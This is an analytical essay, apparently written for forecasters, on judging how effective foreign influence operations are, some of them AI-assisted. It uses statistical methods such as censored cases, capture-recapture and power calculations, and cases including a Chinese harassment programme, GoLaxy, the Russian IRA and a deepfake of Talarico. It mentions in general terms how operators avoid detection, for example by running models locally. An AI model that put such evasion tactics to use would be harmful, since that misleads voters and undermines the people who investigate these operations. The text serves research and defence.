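The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations" and described it as enormous. According to the status reports, it had 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, used more than 100 tactics, and ran AI models on its own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the use of these models, and the claim concerns the programme as a whole, so nobody outside it knows whether the Takaichi campaign used them. If it did, no AI company could have seen the prompts. OpenAI learned of the campaign because one of the programme's employees wanted help wording a report.

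The case also involves both conspicuous and less visible activity. The conspicuous part, the hashtags and memes, is easy to count and did badly. By the user's own account, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

The less visible half of the programme was harassment of the Chinese government's critics. The user described filing thousands of false complaints against the dissident Hui Bo so that X would restrict his account, posting a fake obituary of another dissident, and having operators pose as American immigration officials to warn a third. The user also claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI found signs consistent with some of this. By late November 2025, X had restricted Hui Bo's account and impostor accounts came up first in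 searches for his name, but he was still posting. Checking the other claims would require evidence that only the platforms have or evidence of events offline. The programme looks like a failure from its public posts, but the harassment that outsiders cannot see is the part most likely to have worked.

### Operations stopped before their result was known

Accounts that platforms removed in the first few days are censored cases, a term from medical statistics. If a patient leaves a trial after a month, the doctors know that the patient was alive at one month but not what happened over the following year, so they would be wrong to record either a cure or a death. Similarly, if a platform removes a propaganda account after three days, researchers don't know whether it would have succeeded or failed had it stayed up.

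The rest of the Takaichi campaign continued for at least a while. A YouTube channel its operators created on October 27 uploaded the same video of Takaichi three times, and by November 28 no copy had more than four views. Other accounts started using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag in November, so someone was still trying. The campaign had a month to find an audience on those accounts and did not. A forecaster would be right to record a failure to reach people on the surviving accounts and an unknown result on the removed ones. OpenAI warned that its evidence was probably incomplete. The data centre campaign is more clearly a censored case, because X seems to have suspended every account Linvill found once it had made two or three posts.

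How a forecaster treats censored cases, meaning operations stopped before their outcome was known, can affect the estimated success rate more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose investigators publish 50 operations. Platforms stopped 30 in their first week, 18 ran for months and failed, and 2 succeeded. Counting the 30 as failures gives a success rate of 2 in 50, or 4%, which is correct only if all of them would have failed. Leaving them out gives 2 in 20, or 10%. If all 30 would have succeeded, the rate would be 32 in 50, or 64%.

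Neither extreme is likely, and leaving the cases out is right only if the operations that were stopped resembled those that continued. Platforms may catch the clumsiest accounts first, in which case most of the 30 would have failed anyway. They may also be quickest to catch fast-growing accounts, in which case the 30 would include some of the most promising operations. The best evidence is how each operation was doing when it ended. A network whose audience was doubling every week should be recorded differently from one whose videos had four views after a month.

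Whether to count a quickly removed operation as a failure also depends on the forecast. It should count as one when predicting how much harm influence operations will do while platforms keep removing them, since such removals are part of the world being forecast, but not when predicting what AI-enabled operations could do if platforms stopped looking, since the removal is evidence only about the defences.

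### Estimating how many operations nobody has found

Researchers can estimate the total number of influence operations by comparing lists from two publishers, much as ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark.

Suppose an AI company has published 40 operations, a platform has published 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The AI company found 12 of the platform's 30, or 40%. If the platform's list is a fair sample of all operations, the AI company has found 40% of the total as well. Its 40 cases are 40% of 100, so there are about 100 operations. In general, for lists of length *a* and *b* with *m* cases in common,

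*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different operations, which leaves about 42 of an estimated 100 that neither publisher has found. Because only 12 operations appear on both lists, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130 from chance alone.

The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an operation no more likely to appear on the other. Companies break that assumption when they share tips. Suppose the AI company tells the platform about 8 operations that the platform would otherwise have missed. The platform's list grows from 30 to 38 and the overlap from 12 to 20, so the estimate falls from 100 to 40 × 38 / 20, or 76. The actual number of operations has not changed, but the tips make the two lists appear to cover a larger share of them than they do.

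Such tips were once routine. DiResta recounts that around the 2020 election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group she helped run. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what they received. Stanford researchers and platforms also worked together to identify who was behind a network, since each held part of the evidence. DiResta says in *Scaling Laws* that this cooperation has ended. Publishers' lists are probably shorter as a result, but they are also more independent of each other, which makes them better for estimating overlap. In the data centre case, if X's suspensions led OpenAI to the ChatGPT accounts, or the other way round, the two discoveries count as one.

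Apart from tips, the estimate falls because publishers tend to find the same clumsy operations and miss the same careful ones. Suppose two publishers each independently find 60% of 60 clumsy operations and 5% of 40 careful ones. Each list then has about 38 cases, and about 22 appear on both, so the formula gives a total of about 67 instead of the true 100. Nearly all of the operations missing from the estimate are careful ones.

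The estimate can also be too high. Publishers give the same network different names, and if an analyst fails to recognise 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. OpenAI, for example, noticed that an X account in another Chinese campaign had shared images from Nine-emdash Line, an operation it had exposed in 2025, but judged that this was not enough to prove a connection. In addition, an AI company sees only people who use its models, while a platform sees only people who post there. If few people do both, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

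An operation that runs its own model and works through private messages has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate excludes it. An analyst who has matched the names carefully should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

### Leaks

Leaked documents offer a separate view because they depend on an unhappy insider rather than on an operation's carelessness online. The best-known recent example concerns GoLaxy, the Chinese company with a system for tailoring messages to individual users. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson published the documents in 2025. Benson said in *Scaling Laws* that the source of the documents was a disgruntled employee.

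The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, set up the company. The documents list Chinese intelligence agencies among its clients and describe collecting millions of pieces of data a day from social media and building personas that platforms would struggle to detect. They also refer to operations during the 2020 protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election, and contain profiles of members of the US Congress. Goldstein could not tell what data the company held on those members or whether it had ever sent them anything.

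None of this would have come out of an AI company's logs. A propagandist who wants to avoid the company's investigators can run a language model on a machine they control, as Goldstein did to translate the files in a single night. He did not want to put them into a commercial chatbot, where someone else might see them.

The documents are good evidence of GoLaxy's intentions but poor evidence of its results. Some look like sales presentations, and the claims of success in Hong Kong come only from the company. In Taiwan, the campaign backed a narrative against the Democratic Progressive Party, which won the presidency anyway, though perhaps by a smaller margin. Benson added that researchers do not know whether GoLaxy's personas were few or many, because they have not learned how to spot them.

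DiResta, who took part in the same discussion, mentioned a Russian contractor that boasted in leaked documents that platforms find only 1% of its accounts. The contractor is well placed to count suspensions, since it would notice losing an account, but it also has every reason to impress its client. Even if the figure is right, platforms could detect far more than 1% of its operations. In a network of 500 accounts, 1% is five accounts, and an investigator needs only one to start tracing the network.

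Leaks are also biased towards organisations with many employees and a lot of paperwork, and the people who write that paperwork usually want to look successful. The leaked records of Russia's Social Design Agency have this weakness. Leaks are mainly useful to forecasters for learning what kinds of operation never appear in the reports of platforms and AI companies.

### Why publishers publish

Platforms and AI companies choose which of their discoveries to publish. Announcing many small, failed operations makes a company look vigilant and its product look safe, but a company has reasons to say little or nothing about an operation that used its service to reach millions of people. If companies act on those reasons, published cases will include too few successes, even when investigators have found them.

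OpenAI's record provides some evidence against the worst version of this suspicion. Its February 2026 publication included Operation No Bell, which placed articles on African news sites. OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale. The same publication included a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following, which OpenAI rated at the top of Category Three. So OpenAI does publish operations that spread, but nobody outside the company can say whether it publishes all of them.

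The data centre case involves a different conflict of interest. OpenAI needs data centres, and it was reporting on people who were stirring up opposition to them. Some accounts in the second campaign in the same publication spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, so OpenAI was the target, the investigator and the publisher. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI business with its own data centres. Both companies could gain if Americans saw the opposition as Chinese.

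OpenAI nevertheless rated the activity in Category One, the lowest, and reported no evidence of meaningful spread. That assessment goes against its interest in making the threat look serious. Linvill, who independently checked some of the accounts, reached a similar conclusion and called the episode a "non-story". X's announcement was less helpful because it named none of the accounts, and its headline figure of 200,000 drew attention away from the 200 that had anything to do with AI.

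Twitter, as X was then called, used to release far more. On October 26, 2022, the day before Musk bought the company, it gave researchers the posts of six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis within a week. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 likes, shares and other engagements.

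A complete set of posts is much more useful to a forecaster than a few screenshots, because anyone can work out the whole range of results, including the one tweet in 700,000 that did well, without relying on the company's choice of examples. But it leaves out any networks that Twitter failed to find. DiResta, whose team did much of this work and so has a stake in its reputation, draws from it the rule that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". The rule applies to failures too. A huge number of posts without likes is evidence of a wasteful operation, but it does not show how many effective ones the same government was running elsewhere.

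Political attitudes to such work also affect what becomes public. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, praised X's announcement as a welcome turn towards exposing propaganda. Days later, DiResta accused Rogers of leaking misleading extracts from government files to portray the earlier exposure work as censorship.

### Reduced American monitoring before the 2026 midterms

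Governments can find evidence that companies cannot. The US Justice Department exposed Russia's 2024 payments to right-leaning influencers through a company called Tenet Media. A platform looking at those influencers' accounts would have seen real people with real followers. Finding the payments required investigators who could trace money and issue subpoenas. Paying an established influencer is also one of the most likely ways to reach a large audience, so losing government investigators would hide more successful operations than failed ones.

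The United States has cut back this work since early 2025. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that Attorney General Pam Bondi had ordered an end to the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, to free resources for other priorities and prevent the "weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. The federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, along with 10 regional election security advisers. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the national intelligence office scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved many of its duties to other offices. The centre had helped uncover operations in earlier elections, including an Iranian effort against Donald Trump. An opinion article in the Miami Herald said that the Election Security Group, a joint team from the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency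 that usually works in election years, was missing in 2026.

The government also told the public less. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) noted that, for the first time in nearly a decade, the annual assessment of worldwide threats did not describe foreign threats to elections. The two appointments in the headline show that some coordination survived. CNN, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), reported just before the vote that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. So the government may still have been detecting operations but had mostly lost its means of passing the information on.

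These cuts can change both the number of published cases and the share that succeeded. In the first row of the table, readers see 2 successes and 40 failures. If the cuts halve the chance that any operation becomes public, readers see 1 success and 20 failures, and influence operations seem half as common even though just as many are running. If the cuts instead hide only successes, halving *d_s* from 10% to 5%, readers see 1 success and 40 failures. The published success rate then falls from about 5% to about 2%, although the true rate has not changed.

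Companies and researchers filled part of the gap. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in October X suspended another round of accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia. Clemson researchers and Graphika kept publishing, though Patrick Warren, Linvill's colleague, told Jackson and Hendrix that his team's study relied mostly on tools that count posts without giving access to their text. Outside researchers no longer have cheap access to full posts. These groups are good at finding conspicuous operations such as Storm-1516's, but they have little chance of finding a hidden payment or a private threat.

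A forecaster comparing the 2026 midterms with earlier elections should therefore expect fewer quiet operations in the public record, regardless of what foreign governments did. The absence of a new case like Tenet Media in 2026 is weaker evidence that no such operation took place than it would have been in 2024, when a task force was responsible for finding them.

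## Checking whether an effect on an election could have been measured

Even with a complete list of operations, a forecaster would still need to know whether any of them changed votes. Researchers usually report that they found no effect. That can mean that their method would have detected an effect if there had been one, or that it could never have detected one, just as a bathroom scale can't detect a letter in your pocket.

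### How many people a study needs

The simplest study compares the votes of people who saw an operation's material with those of similar people who did not. The two groups will differ a little by chance even if the material had no effect. Researchers therefore count a difference as an effect only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time (the 5% significance level). Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

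In a close race between two candidates, the number of people a study needs in each group is

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in vote share that the researchers hope to detect. The two 0.5s are the candidates' shares of the vote, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. Detecting a 5-point difference (*d* = 0.05) takes about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 157,000. An effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people because the formula squares *d*.

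| True difference in vote share | People needed in each group | Chance that a study with 1,600 in each group detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 | about 80% |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 20% |
| 1 point | about 39,000 | about 9% |
| Half a point | about 157,000 | about 6% |

The 6% in the last row is barely more than the 5% of studies that would report an effect if there were none. Suppose the claim that a video moved the vote by half a point among people who saw it has a prior of 20%. A study with 1,600 people in each group will find no effect 94% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if the video did nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so finding no effect leaves the forecast at about 20%. With 157,000 people in each group, the study would find no effect only 20% of the time if the claim were true. That result would produce the same headline as the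 smaller study's, but the likelihood ratio would be 0.21 and the forecast would fall to 5%.

A forecaster learns more from the confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the smaller study estimates an effect of zero, its 95% interval still extends about 3.5 points in each direction, which includes effects large enough to decide many elections.

The problem is worse for real operations because they reach few people. If 1% of voters saw the material, a random survey of 3,200 voters would include about 32 who had seen it.

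### A ceiling on the votes an operation could have moved

Researchers who cannot measure an effect can often still work out how large it could have been. Suppose 10 million people vote, an operation reaches 100,000 of them, and 1% of those switch from one candidate to the other. That makes 1,000 switchers. Each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.02 percentage points. In general,

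change in margin = 2 × voters reached × share of them who switch

Someone who stays at home instead of switching moves the margin by one vote, so the factor of two becomes one.

| Voters reached, out of 10 million | Share who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 2,000 votes (0.02 points) |
| 1 million | 1% | 20,000 votes (0.2 points) |
| 5 million | 0.1% | 10,000 votes (0.1 points) |
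| 5 million | 1% | 100,000 votes (1 point) |

No realistic survey could detect the effect in the first row. The vote share among the people reached changed by one point, and detecting that takes about 39,000 people in each group, so researchers would have to survey more than a third of everyone the operation reached. A finding of "no effect" would therefore be uninformative, but the forecaster can still conclude that the operation did not decide any election with a margin above 2,000 votes. To overturn a half-point margin of 50,000 votes at the same rate of persuasion, it would have had to reach 2.5 million voters.

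This method has two weak points. The number of voters reached usually comes from view counts, which include foreigners, children and repeat views but leave out people who heard the story from a friend. The share who switch is a guess unless experiments support it. Even if the maximum number of votes changed is small, it can matter where the race is close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

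### The Russian campaign of 2016

The most thorough attempt to measure an influence operation's effect on votes concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as Americans online. YouGov, a polling firm, surveyed the same 1,496 American Twitter users several times in 2016, from April until just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. These users also shared their Twitter account names. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) collected the 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, then picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as the agency's.

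About 63% of the respondents had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, which suggests that about 32 million Twitter users across the country did. But 70% of the posts' appearances were in the feeds of 15 people, or 1% of the sample, and in every week of the final month at least half of the respondents had none in their feeds. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the final month the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

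Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's preference between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in April with their vote in November. People with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved further towards Trump. The best estimate of the posts' effect was a 0.18-point drop in Trump's share among the respondents, with a 90% confidence interval from a 1.15-point drop to a 0.78-point gain.

The upper end of that interval, a gain of 0.78 points in Trump's share, matters most to a forecaster. Eady and colleagues compare it with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest state, though Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer. The comparison needs two corrections. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the gain would add about 1.6 points to his lead. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American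 adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and were spread evenly across the states, 1.6 points among them would be about a third of a point across the electorate. That could have flipped Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three. So the study is fairly good evidence that the agency's tweets did not decide the election by directly persuading their recipients.

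The study is weaker evidence that the tweets had no effect at all. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.6 points in Trump's share among its respondents, but would have missed a half-point shift about six times in seven. That is still much more precise than the table of sample sizes would suggest for 1,496 people, because Eady and colleagues compared people with their own earlier preferences, and few Americans changed sides between April and November.

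Eady and colleagues also tested opinions on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, along with general ideology and how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 resulting outcomes, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). This rules out a dramatic change in opinion. But they also cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements about immigration and gay and transgender rights moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, and they could have missed an effect ten times that size.

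People did not see the Russian posts at random, so the study cannot prove that the posts had an effect or that they had none. Eady and colleagues knew which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. If many went unread, counting them as exposure probably pushed the estimated effect towards zero. The people with the most Russian posts in their feeds were already strong Republicans, who could hardly become more likely to vote for Trump. The posts might have had more effect on undecided voters, but few undecided voters received them.

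### Why the 2017 study could have missed a large effect

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a different period with much less statistical power. In October and November 2017, they had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, for an experiment on another subject. Twitter then gave them the identities of 4,256 accounts run by the agency, so they could see which respondents had interacted with one. They counted liking or sharing an account's post, following an account, or having a friend who mentioned one.

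About 19% of the respondents had interacted with the agency's trolls at some point, but most had first done so before the first survey, so the two surveys could not capture any change it caused. Bail and colleagues therefore compared the 44 people who first interacted with the trolls between the surveys with the 1,106 who never did. They found no significant difference on any of six measures, which included feelings about the other party, political ideology, and the number of political accounts people followed.

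With 44 people in one group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. If scores on a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards the other party had a standard deviation of 25, the trolls would have had to change people's feelings by about 11 points to have that chance of being detected. Bail and colleagues could detect smaller differences than this because they took people's earlier answers into account, but nothing close to 0.01 standard deviations.

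They checked their result over a longer period, February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of people who had met a troll to 213. A simple comparison could then detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. They also looked separately at people who had met trolls three or more times, in case repetition mattered, but there were only 67. The only opinion measure available for the whole period was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and it showed no significant change either.

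The strongest evidence in this study is descriptive. Among people who interacted with the trolls, those interactions made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and shares on Twitter. The people most likely to interact with trolls already followed mostly their own side and took a strong interest in politics. Both facts suggest that any effect was small, and neither depends on a significance test. Bail and colleagues did not measure votes, left out independents, and began their surveys after Twitter had suspended many of the agency's accounts. They say they could not determine whether the agency influenced the 2016 election.

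### Effects that neither study could see

Both studies miss most of the second-hand effects that Warren and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the tweets moved the people who saw them by 3 points, and those people's conversations moved friends who had not seen them by 2. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 1 point. Eady and colleagues did count some second-hand exposure, because most of the agency's posts reached their respondents through shares by ordinary users. They could not track a story that people retold in their own words, or that spread through Facebook, television or conversation.

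The study also left out images and videos, and the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails, which was a separate Russian operation. The agency's material on Facebook and Instagram reached more people than its tweets, but no comparable study has examined its relationship to voting. The agency also tried to discourage Black Americans from voting. A sample of 1,496 people that resembles the adult population contains fewer than 200 Black respondents. A simple comparison of two groups of 90 Black respondents would reliably detect only a turnout difference above about 20 percentage points, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether that effort worked.

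*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* also objects that people choose whom to follow, so those who met the trolls already differed from those who did not. It describes a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in the tone of their tweets, after the agency's bots contacted them, though the working paper treats this as a correlation. The holiday study compares days rather than people. The trolls posted less on Russian holidays, which have no connection with American politics, so researchers can check whether the candidates' odds of winning were different on those days. This method can pick up second-hand effects, but small effects are also hard to detect this way because odds move for many reasons and a campaign contains few Russian holidays.

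A proper experiment would send troll messages to a random sample of voters during an election. Bail and colleagues say this would probably be the most valid design, but also highly unethical. Outside researchers will therefore continue to measure the effects of covert operations with observational data, and their estimates will usually have wide uncertainty intervals.

### What openly run campaigns achieve

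Researchers can run experiments on ordinary campaigning because candidates and interest groups are willing to leave randomly chosen voters uncontacted. These experiments are the best source for the share of people who might switch their vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements in the United States, and added nine new ones on home visits by canvassers from the organisation Working America. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero, and they increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold.

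An average of zero over 49 experiments is much better evidence than one null result from a small survey. Kalla and Broockman note that many of the earlier experiments were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own. Because the experiments compared randomly assigned individuals, rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the average of zero.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, by the time an election is close, voters have already absorbed the information they care about, and most follow their party. They found exceptions. Campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice, and many months before a general election, though that early effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also sometimes succeeded when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care.

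Working America found such voters by running experiments early in the campaign and then concentrating on the groups that had responded. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition. That is well above the 1% in the ceiling calculation, but it took face-to-face conversations and large experiments, and in some states Working America found nobody to persuade this way.

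Later experiments found an effect slightly above zero. Eady and colleagues cite 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in which watching a campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Researchers in such experiments usually ask for people's views soon after showing the advertisement, so they count some persuasion that would have worn off by election day. The two findings are therefore closer than they look. In a general election between established parties, 1% of the people reached is a generous ceiling on how many votes a typical covert campaign would change.

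Covert operations may persuade more or fewer people than ordinary campaigns do, though. Bail and colleagues expect foreigners to do worse than American campaigners, because they face barriers of language and culture and because people have reason to doubt anonymous accounts. But an operator who poses as a neighbour or a local newspaper avoids the suspicion people feel towards advertisements. An invented scandal is also new to everyone, and Kalla and Broockman explain their estimate of zero effect by saying that campaigns mostly repeat what voters have already heard. If they are right, a fabricated accusation in the last weeks of a race could persuade more people than a leaflet does, at least until news organisations and the candidate answer it.

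The baseline also comes from American campaigns. Călin Georgescu ran as an independent in the crowded first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. That round was more like an American primary, where campaigns do persuade people, so it would be a mistake to apply the baseline's estimate of zero effect to it. The baseline is weak evidence about chatbots that hold long conversations with voters, too, since none of the campaigns it covers used them.

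### The intelligence assessment of the 2024 election

*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, September 2026) describes a classified assessment that American intelligence agencies completed in 2025. Several anonymous people familiar with it said officials found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. They also said Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. Russia's was the largest and aimed to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris, while China targeted particular races.

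The word "interfered" probably has a narrow meaning here. American agencies use "election influence" for any foreign effort to affect an election, including voters' preferences, and "interference" for the subset that targets the technical side, such as registering voters or casting and counting ballots. Matishak writes that the findings are consistent with those on 2020 and 2022, when foreign governments avoided tampering with votes because they thought influence campaigns worked better. If the sources used "interfered" in this narrow sense, the assessment found that nobody had altered the vote. That finding is credible because tampering leaves traces in computer logs and paper ballots, and the agencies look for them.

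If the sources meant that foreign propaganda changed no votes, the finding is much weaker. The agencies study foreign governments, not American voters. After 2016 they expressly declined to judge whether Russia's activities had affected the outcome. The published summary of their work on 2022 covers the "intentions and efforts" of foreign actors (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2023). Measuring persuasion would take something like the YouGov survey on a far larger scale, and nothing in Matishak's account suggests that anyone carried one out.

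The agencies' finding of "no evidence" therefore gives a forecaster good reason to lower an estimate of how often foreign governments alter votes, but almost no reason to change an estimate of how many voters their propaganda persuades. The agencies would probably have found "no evidence" whether or not it persuaded many voters. Matishak's sources expected a public version soon, which may settle what the word meant.

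### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

CNA's news article *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) appeared nine days after the 2026 midterms, whereas Eady and colleagues published their results more than six years after the election they studied. Judgements made so quickly rely on information available straight away, mainly who won and what experts think.

According to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, spending on AI advertisements was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of the advertisements. The Republicans then lost heavily at every level, according to Javaid. The evidence clearly excludes a very large effect, since advertisements that moved everyone by 10 points would have been hard to miss.

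The Republican loss doesn't rule out a modest effect from the AI advertisements. Without them, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the fakes annoyed voters. Comparing races with many AI advertisements to races with few would not settle the question, because campaigns spend most where they fear losing, so the advertisements would seem to cause defeats that were already likely.

There are also too few races to detect a small effect. Suppose a forecaster can predict the margin in each race to within about 5 points, and AI advertisements shifted it by 1 point. By the same reasoning as for voters, detecting that shift would take about 390 races with the advertisements and 390 without, but only about 470 seats in Congress were up for election. Campaigns could measure the effect better by withholding their advertisements from randomly chosen areas, as the groups in Kalla and Broockman's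 experiments withheld letters and visits.

Many specialists were more cautious than the headlines. Shortly before the vote, two research centres brought election researchers together in Washington. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remained open. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes another concern among experts, that voters would start to doubt genuine recordings. An election result cannot measure this, because both candidates' voters may become more doubtful without changing sides.

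Repeating Eady and colleagues' study for foreign operations in 2026 would be difficult. They needed Twitter's list of the Internet Research Agency's accounts and the full feeds of the people they surveyed, and both kinds of data are now hard to get. In September, officials also told congressional staff that they would release no more public warnings about foreign threats before the vote.

### The fake video of James Talarico

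Talarico's victory in the Texas Senate race does not show that the fake video failed, because he might have won by more without it. Republicans did badly across the country that year, and that swing could easily have hidden the damage from one video. A loss would not have shown that the video worked, either. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. Walz and Harris lost, but few people concluded that the accusation had worked, because inflation, immigration and much else were also on voters' minds.

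Talarico faced other fakes besides the video. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several AI-generated advertisements that distorted his words and positions, which a conservative nonprofit group had released by June. Walker reported on another deepfake in his contest with the Republican Ken Paxton. Javaid calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Even a perfect measurement of how much all these fakes hurt him could not isolate the Russian contribution.

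A ceiling calculation is more informative. A very generous assumption is that all of the roughly 850,000 people who viewed the video in its first day were Texans who had not yet voted but later did, even though early voting had opened the day before the release. If 1% of them switched candidates, the margin would move by 17,000 votes, or about 0.2 points if turnout matched the roughly 8 million Texans who voted in the 2022 midterms. If the viewers were instead spread across the country in proportion to population, about 78,000 would be in Texas, and the margin would move by less than 1,600 votes.

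No poll could have detected either figure. Detecting the larger one by comparing polls taken before and after the video would require about 3.5 million respondents in each. Ordinary polls have about a thousand, and their estimates of the margin can easily be off by several points.

The assumed 1% is the weakest part of the estimate, since no one has run field experiments on fabricated accusations against a Senate candidate. If it were 5%, the change would be about 1 point under the generous assumption about viewers. The view count also leaves out later copies, news coverage, and people who heard the accusation from chatbots. That last group was probably small. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and only some of those would have asked about Talarico. However, one of the tools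 that repeated the accusation was the AI summary above Google's search results, which respondents may not have counted as a chatbot.

Talarico's win counts as one case against forecasts that a fake video will decide a Senate race. It shouldn't lower the estimate of how many votes such a video can move, because he could have won whether it moved none or 80,000. A video that takes 0.2 points from its target wouldn't change the result of most races, but it would change one that the target would otherwise have won by 0.1.

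## Finding what limited the operation and whether AI removes the limit

To change an election result, a covert campaign has to produce content and distribute it through accounts that have an audience. People then have to pay attention, some of them have to change their minds, and the change has to last until they vote. The race also has to be close enough for those votes to matter. AI might greatly improve some of these steps and leave others unchanged, so a forecaster studying a failed operation needs to know which step limited it.

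### An operation with too few followers

Suppose an operation's accounts can reach 50,000 voters. One in five of them pays attention, one in twenty of those switches candidate, and one in five of the switchers still feels the same way on election day. The number of votes that change is

50,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 100

If the other side leads by 20,000 votes, the operation needs 10,000 switched votes to draw level, a hundred times what it has.

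| What the operation improves | Votes switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Ten times as many posts from the same accounts | 100 |
| Messages that persuade twice as many readers | 200 |
| Changes of mind that never fade | 500 |
| Accounts that reach 5 million voters | 10,000 |

Posting ten times as much would achieve nothing because the same 50,000 people would see the posts. Even an operation that doubled its persuasiveness and made every change of mind permanent would switch only 1,000 votes. Distribution is the limiting factor here, because improving the other steps would not have helped enough. The closeness of the race matters just as much, since the original operation would have reversed a lead of 150 votes without any improvement.

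A failed operation is mainly evidence about what limited it. For example, no copy of the video that Chinese operators posted about Sanae Takaichi had more than four views, so nobody learned whether Japanese voters would have believed it. Past failures remain a good guide to the future if AI improves only the steps that were not holding operations back, but they are a poor one if AI removes the limit, because the next operation will then get further before something else stops it.

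The example assumes that extra posts never reach extra readers, which is too strict for platforms that recommend posts by strangers. If each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a large audience, 1,000 posts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one that does, and 10,000 posts have about a 63% chance. More posts also give investigators more to find. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between the volume of content and the audience it reaches as "complex and nonlinear".

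### Six tweets from one prompt

"Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar, came close to a natural experiment on distribution. Its main user asked ChatGPT for seven English tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

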